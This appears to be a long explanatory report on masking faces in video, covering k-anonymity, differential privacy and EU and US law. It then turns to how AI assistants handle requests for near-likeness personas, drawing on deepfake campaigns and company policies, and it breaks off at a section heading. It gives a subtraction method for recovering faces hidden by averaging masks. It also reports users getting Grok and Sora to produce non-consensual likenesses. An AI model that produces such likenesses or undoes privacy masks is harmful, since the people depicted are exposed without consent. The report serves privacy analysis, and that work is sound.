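A company that sells masked video would like a certificate that nobody can identify the people in it. Mathematicians can prove limits on what an attacker could learn, but for faces these guarantees have often covered only a pixel or a single photograph, rather than the person as a whole. Data protection law covers the person, but whether it treats a masked video as anonymous depends on who holds the video and can change as technology improves.

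### Hiding each face among others

A data release is k-anonymous if each person's record is identical to those of at least *k* − 1 other people. Newton, Sweeney and Malin applied this idea to faces in 2005 with an algorithm called k-Same. It sorts photographs into groups of *k* similar faces and replaces every face in a group with the group's average.

Suppose a collection shows 12 people and *k* is 4. The algorithm releases three different faces, each shared by four people. The name an attacker gives to a face can be right for only one of those four, so he can identify at most three of the 12. *Measuring Re-identification Risk* (2023) proves the general rule that an attacker who targets a random person in a k-anonymous release will be right at most 1/*k* of the time.

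The rule doesn't cover an attacker who already knows something about his target. If he knows that the other three people in her group were abroad on the day of the interview, he can identify her. If all four were patients at the same clinic, anyone who knows that she is in the group learns that she was a patient, even without picking her out.

k-Same also assumes that each person appears only once, and *IdentityDP* (2021) notes that several pictures of one person weaken the protection. Suppose the algorithm hides a woman among nine people in one photograph and among nine different people in another. An attacker who knows that both pictures show the same person only has to look for the name that is in both groups. A video could give him thousands of such pictures.

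The algorithm also needs the whole collection at the start. Todt and colleagues point out that its guarantee doesn't allow for people added later, and that there is no simple way to split the masked collection without breaking the guarantee. That rules out using the algorithm on footage from a street camera, which keeps filming new people.

For their own tests, Todt and colleagues therefore averaged each face with the *k* − 1 most similar faces from a separate collection. This works on any number of pictures, but the 1/*k* limit no longer applies because nobody else has to share the result. If *k* is 10 and an attacker can work out which nine faces the software added, he can recover the original by subtraction:

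original = 10 × masked face − sum of the nine added faces

The trained network in *Fantômas* didn't have those nine faces, and it recovered little. But in tests by Hanisch and colleagues, a recogniser identified the right person about 90% of the time from hand-picked groups of three masked with k-Same-Pixel. If the guarantee had held, that rate would have been at most 50%, even with *k* set to 2.

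The 2026 toolbox by Wei and colleagues still includes k-Same, with *k* set to 10 by default. The basic version of k-Same averages ten similar faces from a reference collection. Two people get the same masked face only if they have the same ten lookalikes, so setting *k* to 10 doesn't prove that anyone is hidden among ten people.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a program releases. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *M* be a program that includes some randomness. *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *R*,

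Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *R*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *R*] + *δ*

The number *ε* is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. *δ* is a small allowance for failure. If both are zero, the record has no effect on the result.

The budget limits how confident an attacker can become that a program used someone's record. The table shows the highest confidence the attacker could reach after seeing the result, with *δ* at zero.

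| Privacy budget *ε* | If he started at 50% | If he started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually reveal less. But with a privacy budget of 10, the proof rules out almost nothing, so the term "differentially private" means little unless the budget is also given.

The guarantee holds against every attacker, including one whose tools don't exist yet. But it protects a "record", and the mask's designer decides what counts as one.

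### Why protecting pixels doesn't protect a person

In some masks, the record is a pixel or a small number of pixels. One of them, DP Snow, turns a random share of the pixels grey. If that share is 90%, any particular pixel has a 90% chance of being hidden, which is an *ε* of 0 and a *δ* of 0.1 under the definition. (Todt and colleagues give *δ* as the share of pixels replaced, but greying out more pixels would then weaken the guarantee.) On a face of 10,000 pixels, 1,000 are still visible, and a trained network can use them to fill in the rest.

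DP Pix averages the pixels in each block of a picture and adds random noise to the averages. Suppose its privacy budget *ε* is 1 for a change to one pixel. In a 10,000-pixel picture, two people's faces can differ in every pixel, and the budgets add up, so *ε* for a whole face is 10,000. The factor e^*ε* then has more than 4,000 digits, which is far too large for the guarantee to be of any use.

To get a budget of 1 for the whole face, DP Pix would need far more noise. If a grey picture has 100 blocks, swapping one face for another could change each block's brightness by up to 255, or 25,500 in total. The noise in each block would need a typical size of 25,500, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, so the finished picture would be pure static.

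### What a guarantee over people would require

A guarantee over people requires a single masked picture to be almost equally likely whoever stood in front of the camera. A generator can achieve this for the face alone by creating a random new one without using the original. But the hair, clothes, build and movements would still depend on the real person. A guarantee that covered those too would remove the gestures and story that a witness wants her audience to see.

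*IdentityDP* applies differential privacy to a face's identity, which is a better choice than applying it to the pixels. However, noise added to a face embedding protects only the information in that embedding. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover pose or hairstyle if the generator gets them from another source.

Video uses up a privacy budget quickly. A ten-minute video at 25 frames per second has 15,000 frames. If the software draws new noise for each frame with a budget of 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 150. A tighter calculation gives about 7 if *δ* can be one in 100,000, which is still a weak guarantee. Choosing one random identity and keeping it throughout the video would use the budget only once.

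Differential privacy is better suited to training a generator, because the loss in quality is spread across many people. If DP Pix averaged the faces of 10,000 people before adding noise, a budget of 1 per person would require noise of only about 2.5 brightness levels. The result would be a clear picture that doesn't show any particular person. To train a generator this way, developers limit how much each photograph can change the model and add noise to the combined change. A larger budget allows less noise, which improves the pictures but weakens privacy. The noise tends to hide features that only a few people share, so quality drops first for unusual faces.

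Developers have to decide whether the privacy budget applies to each photograph or each person. If the budget is 1 per photograph, someone with 20 photographs in the collection has a total budget of 20, which allows an attacker's odds that the person is in the data to rise by a factor of up to 485 million. The guarantee also protects only the people in the training data, not the person whose face is being masked, and it can't prevent a generated face from resembling a stranger by chance.

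Without such a guarantee, synthetic data can still expose people. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso attacked synthetic tables made from census and hospital records, trying to work out whether a given person was in the original data and to infer private facts about them. The tables either failed to stop these attacks or lost much of their usefulness, and it was hard to predict which records would remain exposed. People with unusual records were at particular risk.

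### When European law calls data anonymous

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information about an identified or identifiable person. Recital 26, part of its introduction, says that deciding whether someone is identifiable should take into account all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. If none of those means would identify the person, the data is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

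The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how to apply the test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

Under the draft, an attacker can identify someone without learning their name, just by telling them apart from others in a way that lets him treat them differently. In the EDPB's example, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. That person would still stand out with a generated face, because the suit and the dog would remain visible.

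The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that it may be insignificant if identifying someone is impossible, illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and work. This is a test of effort, so no particular value of *k* or *ε* passes it automatically. *Anonymisation After SRB*, digidata's commentary on the draft, notes that the draft gives no guidance on when to use k-anonymity, differential privacy or synthetic data.

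In some ways, the EDPB's approach is stricter than the usual tests of masks:

- The possible attackers include partners, friends, colleagues, dishonest employees, journalists and foreign intelligence agencies, depending on who might receive the data.
- The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify the people in the data, because motives can change and identification can happen by accident.
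- A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, so a good average score isn't enough.
- A ban on identification in a contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition, and an actual law counts for less if there is evidence that people ignore it.

In other ways, the legal test is more lenient, because an attack has to produce an answer reliable enough to act on. The EDPB describes someone who estimates the salaries of all employees in a large organisation, gets one right and can't tell which. That doesn't count as identification. By the same reasoning, a face search that returns ten strangers and the right person has not yet identified anyone. But if the searcher can easily check all eleven, the test would apply to the search and the checking together.

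The draft also offers three technical criteria. Data is safely anonymous if it contains no unique combination of details about one person, if nobody can link it to other data about that person, and if nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about that person from it. Data that fails any of these criteria needs further analysis. A masked interview with a witness will nearly always fail the first, because it is a long, detailed record of a single person. It will probably also fail the second if her family has home videos or a newspaper has reported the events she describes.

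### Applying the test to generated faces

The EDPB suggests a way to check whether an inference about someone comes from her data. The developer runs the same process twice, once with her records and once without. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from general knowledge about the population. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much the results of the two runs can differ.

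To test a synthetic face that resembles a real woman, the developer would have to leave out every photograph known to show her, because the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) counts them all as one record. A useful privacy budget should also cover all the known photographs of a person together.

The face generator may also count as personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB concluded that an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from the model, or of obtaining it through ordinary use, is insignificant.

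### Does it matter who keeps the original?

Whether a masked video is anonymous can depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed this in a case about written comments, *EDPS v SRB* (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It replaced their identities with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the writers.

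The court held that coded data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. If the recipient can't realistically identify the writers, the data may be anonymous for that recipient. But the agency could identify the writers when it collected their comments, so it should have told them about Deloitte. The court also found that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it. The case concerned the privacy law for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the same reasoning to the GDPR.

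A mapping company that masks its street video is in a similar position. The table applies the EDPB's draft to the people who might hold the masked video.

| Who holds the masked video | Is it personal data for them? |
|---|---|
| The company, which kept the originals | Yes |
| A contractor who labels the video for the company | Yes, even without the originals |
| An independent buyer with no realistic way to identify anyone | Probably not |
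| An independent buyer with unmasked footage of the same street that day | Yes, if matching the two is realistic |
| The company after it deletes the originals | It depends on what the masked video still reveals |

The contractor's position follows the company's because the contractor works on its behalf. Otherwise, companies could avoid the law by outsourcing.

Deleting the originals removes the easiest way to identify people, but not the others. If a trained network can restore the faces, or a pedestrian's coat can be matched to one in a shop's recording, the masked video is still personal data for anyone who could realistically use those methods. Destroying the key to a reversible mask also leaves those methods available.

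Keeping the originals can also affect whether the masked copies other people hold are anonymous. In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company shares masked information with a public authority and keeps the originals on a poorly protected server. The masked information is anonymous for the authority, which obeys the law, but not for criminals who could intercept it and then break into the server. The company decides to improve its security and test again.

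A published film has to meet a higher standard because anyone can watch it. The EDPB cites an earlier case about an EU press release, in which the court considered what investigative journalists, not just ordinary readers, could find out. By that standard, *Welcome to Chechnya* would be hard to call anonymous, since relatives who know the stories can watch it. The film could still be legal, because the GDPR allows people to use personal data with a legal basis such as consent. But a broadcaster in the same position shouldn't tell its interviewees that the result is anonymous.

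Even a correct assessment can go out of date. The EDPB expects identification to get easier as technology improves and more data becomes available, and anonymous data can become personal data again. It therefore recommends repeating the assessment periodically.

### Will the definition change?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that under the first two, information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't realistically identify anyone from it, even if another organisation can. Under the third, it wouldn't become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone.

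An article published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus*, argues that none of this is new because the court had already said it. The regulators disagreed. In a joint statement, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said went against the court's decisions and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". (The EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions.)

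The regulators' objection is strongest for the third sentence. The EDPB reads the *SRB* judgment to mean that if a company is likely to pass data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data is also personal for the company. Under the Commission's wording, the GDPR might not apply to a company that can't identify the pedestrians in its masked video but sells the video to one that can.

The member states also rejected the change and agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They would add wording on coded data and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the existing definition applies for now.

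### A checklist in American health law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but its health privacy law, HIPAA, offers something closer to a certificate. A hospital can treat records as de-identified if it removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and knows of no way to identify the patients from what remains. The list includes full-face photographs "and any comparable images", voice prints, most dates, and places smaller than a state. Alternatively, a qualified expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small.

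The checklist is easier to follow than the European test, but it wasn't written for generated faces, and it's unclear whether a new face on a real patient's head is a "comparable image". The last item on the list is any other unique identifying characteristic, which could include an unusual walk. The rules cover health providers, insurers and their contractors, so a mapping company or film-maker usually couldn't rely on them.

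### What can a vendor honestly claim?

brighter AI's phrase "non-reversible synthetic face overlays" is a claim that nobody can restore the original face. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the video is anonymous, because someone could still recognise a pedestrian's clothes, walk or surroundings. It also provides no mathematical guarantee unless the vendor states what the guarantee protects and how strong it is.

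W5's assurance that AI could not "unmask" its interviewees is broader. To support it, the programme would need evidence about trained attacks on its own masks and about whether voices and stories could identify the interviewees. The word "synthetic" can also mislead, as it did with CemiFace.

The EDPB says organisations should not describe data as "anonymous", "de-identified" or "de-personalised" if people are still identifiable. It also expects them to keep records of how they masked the data and tested the result. The duty falls on the organisation responsible for the data, so a mapping company can't simply repeat its supplier's advertising claims.

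A vendor could still make a useful claim by reporting a specific test. It could say, for example, that in November 2026 a recogniser retrained on its masked pictures found the right person 3% of the time in a group of 500, and that the product doesn't hide clothes, movement or speech. A customer could check that claim, repeat the test a year later and decide whether 3% is low enough for the people in the video.

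## How should an AI assistant handle a request for a near-likeness persona?

People can also ask a general AI assistant for a mask, sometimes in the form of a near-likeness persona, an invented character with a different name whose face, voice or biography closely resembles a real person's. The assistant should usually help if the person resembled is the user, has agreed, or is a public figure in an obvious joke. Otherwise, if the persona resembles a private person, the assistant should usually offer a character less like them. It should refuse if the persona is meant to deceive an audience. These are judgements that laws and company rules partly support, but neither defines how close a resemblance is too close.

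### Who could be harmed?

| Request | Who is most exposed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An avatar close to the user's own face | The user | She trusts it to hide her, and software still matches it to her photographs |
| A disguise for a source who has agreed | The source, and anyone the new face resembles | Viewers identify the source anyway, or blame a stranger for her words |
| A look-alike or sound-alike of a public figure | The public figure and the audience | People believe in a statement or endorsement that never happened |
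| A persona modelled on a private person | The private person | Her acquaintances recognise her, and she has little power to respond |
| A composite for fiction or research | Usually nobody | One real person supplies too many of the details |
| Fake accounts | The audience | Readers mistake one operator for many independent people |

Changing a persona's face doesn't always protect the person it resembles. *Inside the dark market stealing real identities online*, from Tom's Guide, describes a creator named Paige who found her video online with another woman's face on it. The outfit, voice and seatbelt were still hers. Thousands of her followers reported the copy, and the platform rejected every report within 48 hours.

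Sometimes a persona imitates a group more than any one member of it. Black Enterprise summarises a Glamour UK investigation into AI-generated influencers modelled on Black women. The influencers' dance and lifestyle videos attract millions of views, often without the knowledge of the women whose content inspired them. If such a character borrows a little from 50 women, no single woman's permission would settle whether it is fair.

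### The dispute over "Sky"

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her the previous September to voice the system, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. On the day of the demonstration, Altman posted the single word "her". OpenAI withdrew the voice within a week but said that it belonged to another actress using her natural voice. The Washington Post then reported on records and recordings that supported this account. OpenAI had hired the actress months before Altman first approached Johansson.

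Researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky's voice with those of about 600 actresses for the broadcaster NPR. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than 98% of them, but about a dozen were at least as close. A similarity score can't show whom a company meant to imitate. Altman's approaches and his post are better evidence of what he wanted, though they don't show that anyone told Sky's actress to copy Johansson.

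If Johansson's refusal gave her control over every similar voice, the actress who voiced Sky would need Johansson's permission to work using her own natural voice. American courts have avoided this problem by looking for deliberate imitation. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), an advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When she refused, it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound like Midler. An appeals court ruled that Midler could sue.

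An AI assistant is in much the same position as the singer who received that instruction. It may not be able to tell whom a finished voice resembles, but it can read the request. "Like Johansson, but different enough that she can't complain" identifies one person and shows that the user expects her to object, whereas "a warm, slightly husky voice" describes many people.

### The "Stolen Faces" network

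*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes 257 TikTok and 36 Instagram accounts that made real influencers appear to say things they had not said. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which people played 22.1 million times. Most of the videos were about Canada, and many were about its trade war with the United States. Over that period, the network grew from three active accounts and two videos a day to 157 active accounts and 108 videos a day.

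The network took the first 21 seconds of a video in which the American creator Ashley Hetherington shared her thoughts about dating. It redrew her lips to fit an AI voice and looped the footage forwards and backwards for 200 seconds, so that she appeared to discuss Canadian job losses. The pixels of her hair and eyes closely matched the original, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.84 (1 would be identical), but the correlation for her mouth was only 0.61. Another account used a single clip of the creator Andrei Jikh for six different scripts in eight days, including one that described Canada's economy as collapsing and another that described the country as building a future beyond the United States.

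This harmed both the influencers and their viewers. The network's most-viewed story, about a 48-hour ultimatum from Donald Trump, was made up and got 5.1 million views. For *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*, Serapio (2026) interviewed Cole Bennett, a political commentator who learned about fakes of himself when his followers sent them to him.

None of the videos disclosed that AI had altered them, and TikTok applied its AI label to only 4% of those built on real creators' footage. Every account was still active on 11 November, the day before the report came out. Two days later, TikTok said it had removed accounts linked to the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026).

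These fakes were exact likenesses, so the researchers could compare each one with its original. If the fakes had shown an invented woman who only resembled Hetherington, the researchers would have had no original to find.

The operators could also have deceived people without using anyone's face. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) found 20 YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession from Canada through AI avatars and paid American voice actors, who often posed as Albertans. Their videos had nearly 40 million views. In the United States, The New York Times counted at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated influencers promoting pro-Trump messages, according to Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026). An assistant that checked only whether a face belonged to a real person would have approved all of these avatars.

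### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the use of someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This rules out a realistic double presented as the real person but allows an obvious caricature. The rule sets no threshold for how closely an invented face must resemble someone before it counts as their likeness. A separate rule bans deceit and impersonation, which would cover most fake accounts whatever they look like.

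OpenAI has been stricter about editing. Its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) required explicit consent before anyone edited a picture of a real person. Under that rule, a user who uploads a stranger's portrait and asks for "someone almost like her" needs the stranger's consent, even if the result has a new name.

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls its formal framework for how models behave. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules that include protecting people's privacy, respecting creators' rights and always using the selected preset voice. The voice rule stops a user from persuading the assistant to imitate another voice. It wouldn't have prevented the dispute over Sky, because Sky was itself a preset.

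Anthropic's *Usage Policy* puts more weight on deception. It bans impersonating real people, or creating fake personas, to mislead audiences about where content comes from, with an exception for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". It also bans fake accounts that exaggerate how many people hold a view. Its privacy rules don't mention fictional characters who happen to look like a real person. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Claude is meant to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response to all of them. This helps because a request for a look-alike seldom comes with proof of its purpose.

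Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 banned deceptively impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure, with exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. xAI's policy of January 2025 was more permissive. It barred users from violating anyone's privacy or right of publicity and from depicting real people pornographically, but had no detailed rule on personas. The guidelines of Character.AI, where users build characters to chat with, go further than both by covering a person's "persona" as well as name and likeness. As quoted by ConductAtlas, they forbid using any of these "without permission or outside of permissible contexts", so a biography could break the rule even without a picture.

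There is little public evidence of how well models follow these rules. OpenAI has started collecting difficult prompts to test its models against each principle in the Model Spec, but a single score for privacy or creators' rights wouldn't show much about how the models handle look-alikes. The best-known evidence comes from failures. OpenAI's rules banned impersonation in July 2025, yet by October users of its video app Sora had made deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. OpenAI then stopped the app from producing celebrities' likenesses or voices, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). In January 2026, a year after xAI had banned pornographic likenesses, users of X were getting its Grok model to undress real women in photographs.

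A useful test would send a model pairs of requests that differ in one respect, such as a politician in an absurd sketch and the same politician in a realistic confession. It would count needless refusals as well as harmful answers, since a model that refuses every request for a face would otherwise get a perfect score.

### When the law requires a label

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide a generator to put a machine-readable mark in its output, and anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake to add a label that people can see or hear. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the mark, and a ban on intimate deepfakes took effect the same day, according to iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code, announced in the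 European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), gives companies practical steps for complying.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" in its July guidelines to include people who could plausibly exist. A wholly invented face can therefore need a label, whether or not anyone finds a person it resembles. The classification also depends on what the audience expects, regardless of intention, so a cloned voice for an audiobook character isn't a deepfake if listeners aren't misled about who is narrating.

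The Commission requires a machine-readable mark when a face is replaced, but not when it is blurred, which it counts as a minor edit. It also names untruthful representations of people in documentaries as likely to mislead. A broadcaster that gives a witness a realistic new face should therefore expect to label it, and can't rely on the lighter rule for art, because the informative side of a work prevails over the creative side. The label needn't endanger the witness, since W5 and other programmes tell viewers about the mask anyway. But if the machine-readable mark reveals which tool made the face, an adaptive attacker learns which software to train against.

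The labelling duty has a large gap. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media falls outside the Act, unless they regularly earn money that way. An ex-boyfriend who creates a fictional woman who closely resembles his former partner has no duty under the Act to label her.

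When it's evident to the audience that a work is satire or fiction, the maker must still disclose a deepfake but can do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. An AI influencer that only demonstrates a sponsored product doesn't qualify for this lighter duty. A label never makes an unlawful deepfake lawful, and the people shown keep their rights under data protection law and national laws on images and voices.

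### When the law protects a likeness

Denmark is trying to give everyone such a right. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) dates the government's bill to 8 October 2026. The bill would ban sharing lifelike digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent, but parliament still had to approve it, as The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) noted. By December, Olson's *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (2026) described a "new deepfake regime" that individuals could use to have content taken down under the EU's law on online platforms. That suggests the bill has passed, though anyone relying on it would need to check the statute and its starting date. If a persona only resembles someone, whether the ban covers it would depend on how lifelike an imitation has to be.

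In the United States, legal protection varies by state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects every individual's voice, including simulations that listeners can readily attribute to that person. California lets people sue over commercial use of their likeness, and courts have applied this right to more than faces. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the court allowed the game-show presenter Vanna White to pursue a claim over an advertisement showing a robot with a blonde wig, a gown and a game board like hers. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, even those that resemble no real person.

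The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. Its test is also whether people can readily identify the individual, so it might or might not cover a near-likeness. memacta's *AI Likeness & Consent Policy* lists the bill among federal proposals the company is monitoring. The policy also names California's SB 1047 as a likeness law, but that was a bill about the dangers of large AI models, and the governor vetoed it. Such errors are a reason not to treat a vendor's summary as legal advice. The Take It Down Act of 2025, a federal law already in force, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones.

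### Consent, purpose or a label?

One position is that an assistant should refuse to create a near-likeness unless the person resembled has consented. She takes the risk without benefiting, and she isn't in the conversation to object. Complaining afterwards works badly, as Paige found. A consent rule is also simple, and a user can't get around it by describing his intentions persuasively.

The rule is impossible to follow literally, though, because almost every face resembles a stranger's by chance. It would also let politicians block jokes about them. Requiring consent only when the user is aiming at a particular person avoids the first problem, but politicians could still block satire. It also would not stop avatars like the ones that posed as Albertans, since an operator could pay an actor who agreed to the use of his face.

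A second position is to decide by purpose and likely harm. A face that is harmless in a novel can be harmful in a dating profile, so it makes sense to consider where the persona will appear and who might believe it is real. Anthropic's policy mostly works this way. But people lie about their purposes, and the assistant usually sees only a few messages.

An AI assistant can give less weight to what users claim and more to what they ask for. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people each upload a portrait of a woman they don't know and ask for a character who looks almost the same. 950 want an illustration, and 50 want to deceive someone who knows her. A noticeably different face would serve most of the 950 almost as well and be nearly useless to the 50, so the assistant doesn't have to work out who is lying. This approach accounts less easily for the fact that a private woman may reasonably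 object to a look-alike even if it does her no measurable harm.

A third group would allow near-likenesses if they are labelled. They argue that satire needs a recognisable target, and that the people most worth satirising are the least likely to consent. Novelists have long based characters on real people. If the audience knows that a character is artificial, nobody is deceived, and a company doesn't have to judge which jokes are acceptable. European law partly follows this approach by imposing a lighter duty on evident satire.

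But people who want to deceive don't add labels, and the 4% that TikTok caught suggests platforms won't reliably add them either. Labels also protect the audience much more than the person shown. A woman's colleagues can read "made with AI" under a degrading picture and still pass it round the office.

The most defensible policy combines the three, according to who would be harmed. This is a judgement about whose interests should count most:

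- For a private person, consent should decide, because she has no public role that others need to discuss and few means of answering back.
- For a public figure, purpose should decide. Criticism and comedy need no permission, but false endorsements and realistic fake statements do.
- For any realistic persona that strangers will see, the assistant should suggest a visible label, even where the law doesn't require one.

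Sexual images of an identifiable adult should always require that person's own consent, and sexual images of children should be refused whatever anyone says.

### Why consent and resemblance are hard to check

A user can say that the person a persona resembles agreed to it, whether or not she did. Stronger checks exist, but they require people to share sensitive information. To join YouTube's tool for finding videos that use their likeness, for example, people must submit a government ID and a short video selfie, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. This proves who someone is, but not that she agreed to a particular character or to every later use of it.

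Checking a witness's identity also creates a new record of her face. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* mentions that about 2,500 files linked to the identity-checking company Persona were accessible online. For someone hiding from her family, such a check could be more dangerous than the persona. An assistant that helps a film-maker disguise a witness should therefore avoid asking for her name or documents. If the new face isn't based on a real person's, no donor's consent needs checking.

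Checks can also block the people they are meant to help. Fortune (2024) describes a young woman, Suarez, who hired a company to remove face-swapped images of her. Instagram said it wasn't clear whether the company had the right to complain on her behalf, and asked her to report again herself.

Detecting an unnamed likeness is harder still. A user can avoid a filter for names by describing a famous actor feature by feature. The company could compare each generated face with a gallery of public figures, but it would get many false matches. Suppose the gallery holds 10,000 people and the recogniser has a false acceptance rate of 1 in 100,000 per comparison. A face that isn't meant to resemble anyone in the gallery then has about a 9.5% chance of matching someone. If 10 requests in 1,000 target a person in the gallery and the filter catches eight, it would also flag about 94 innocent requests,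 so only about 8% of its alarms would be right.

An alarm from the filter is a good reason to generate a different face, but not to accuse the user of anything. The filter would help private people only if the company collected their faces too. OpenAI's policy forbids customers to build face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and a company with such a rule would need a very good reason to build a database of everyone's faces itself.

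An assistant has better evidence that a persona depicts a real person when the user uploads a reference photograph, names someone, or combines a face with a real biography. It can then ask whether that person is the user or someone who has agreed to the likeness. The user may lie, but an honest user who hadn't thought about the other person may change the request.

### Six requests

The replies below are judgements, and a reasonable company could draw some of the lines elsewhere.

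A woman uploads her own photograph and asks for an avatar to use in an online support group, one that her friends would recognise but face search would not. The assistant should make her an avatar, because the avatar would resemble only her, but it should first tell her that the two aims conflict. It could say, "If your friends can tell it's you, it's safest to assume that a determined stranger can too. I'd suggest keeping your age and style and changing the face."

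If a journalist wants to use a colleague's face to disguise a source who has agreed to be filmed, the assistant should help. It doesn't need to know who the source is. It should ask whether the colleague understands that viewers may connect him with everything the source says, and offer an invented face if he hasn't agreed to that. It should also mention that people can recognize the source by her clothes, voice and story, and suggest that she review the finished video before anyone else sees it.

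If a start-up asks for an app voice "like Scarlett Johansson's, but legally different", the assistant should decline to design a voice to resemble hers. Replacing her name with a list of her vocal habits would not change the request. The assistant can write a new brief based on what the app needs, such as clear speech at low volume and a calm pace, and suggest hiring an actor who works in her own voice. If the result happens to resemble someone famous, the brief will show that the resemblance was unintended.

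A novelist might ask an AI assistant for a villain with his former manager's limp, divorce, home town and job. The assistant shouldn't refuse, because fiction drawn from life is legitimate. But several ordinary facts together can identify one person, and readers who recognise the manager may believe she committed the invented crimes. The assistant can keep what the story needs, perhaps her way of humiliating people in meetings, and change the town, the limp and the divorce. If the novelist insists on every detail and also wants a portrait made from her staff photograph, the assistant should decline the portrait. Researchers who need sample profiles can build each one from general statistics instead of altering a real record.

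Suppose a comedian wants a video of a prime minister singing about the housing shortage from the roof of a tent. If its provider's rules allow it, the assistant should help without asking for the minister's consent, because the scene criticises a policy and nobody is likely to mistake it for news. The assistant should put a label in the picture, because captions disappear when people repost a clip. If the comedian then asks for a realistic recording of the minister admitting to bribery "for the same sketch", its answer should change, because that recording would deceive people once someone cut it out of the show.

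Suppose a campaign consultant asks an AI assistant to invent 20 local women, each with a face, a family and opinions about a referendum, to comment under news stories. The assistant should refuse to make any of them, even if the faces resemble nobody and the opinions are sincere, because readers would think 20 neighbours had written comments that all came from one consultant. The assistant could instead help write a post under the campaign's own name, or questions for interviews with real residents.

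### What can an assistant truthfully say about anonymity?

An assistant usually knows what was used to generate a face but very little about who will try to identify the person behind it, so it should limit its claims to what it knows.

| Tempting claim | What it could say instead |
|---|---|
| "Nobody will be able to identify you." | "This hides your face. It doesn't hide your voice, your clothes or what you say." |
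| "Your real face can't be recovered." | "I made this face without using yours, so it holds no copy to recover. The rest of the picture is unchanged." |
| "This person doesn't exist." | "I invented this face, but it may resemble a real person by chance." |
| "Face recognition can't match this." | "One recogniser didn't match it today. Someone who trains software on masks like this might do better." |

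The second reply is true only if the generator never received the original face. If the user uploaded a selfie and the software altered it, the assistant should say that traces may remain. If it doesn't know how the image tool works, it should say that too. If someone's life depends on the answer, the assistant should also advise her not to publish until a specialist has tested the mask and someone she trusts has watched the video for clues that software would miss.

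### When to suggest a more distant persona

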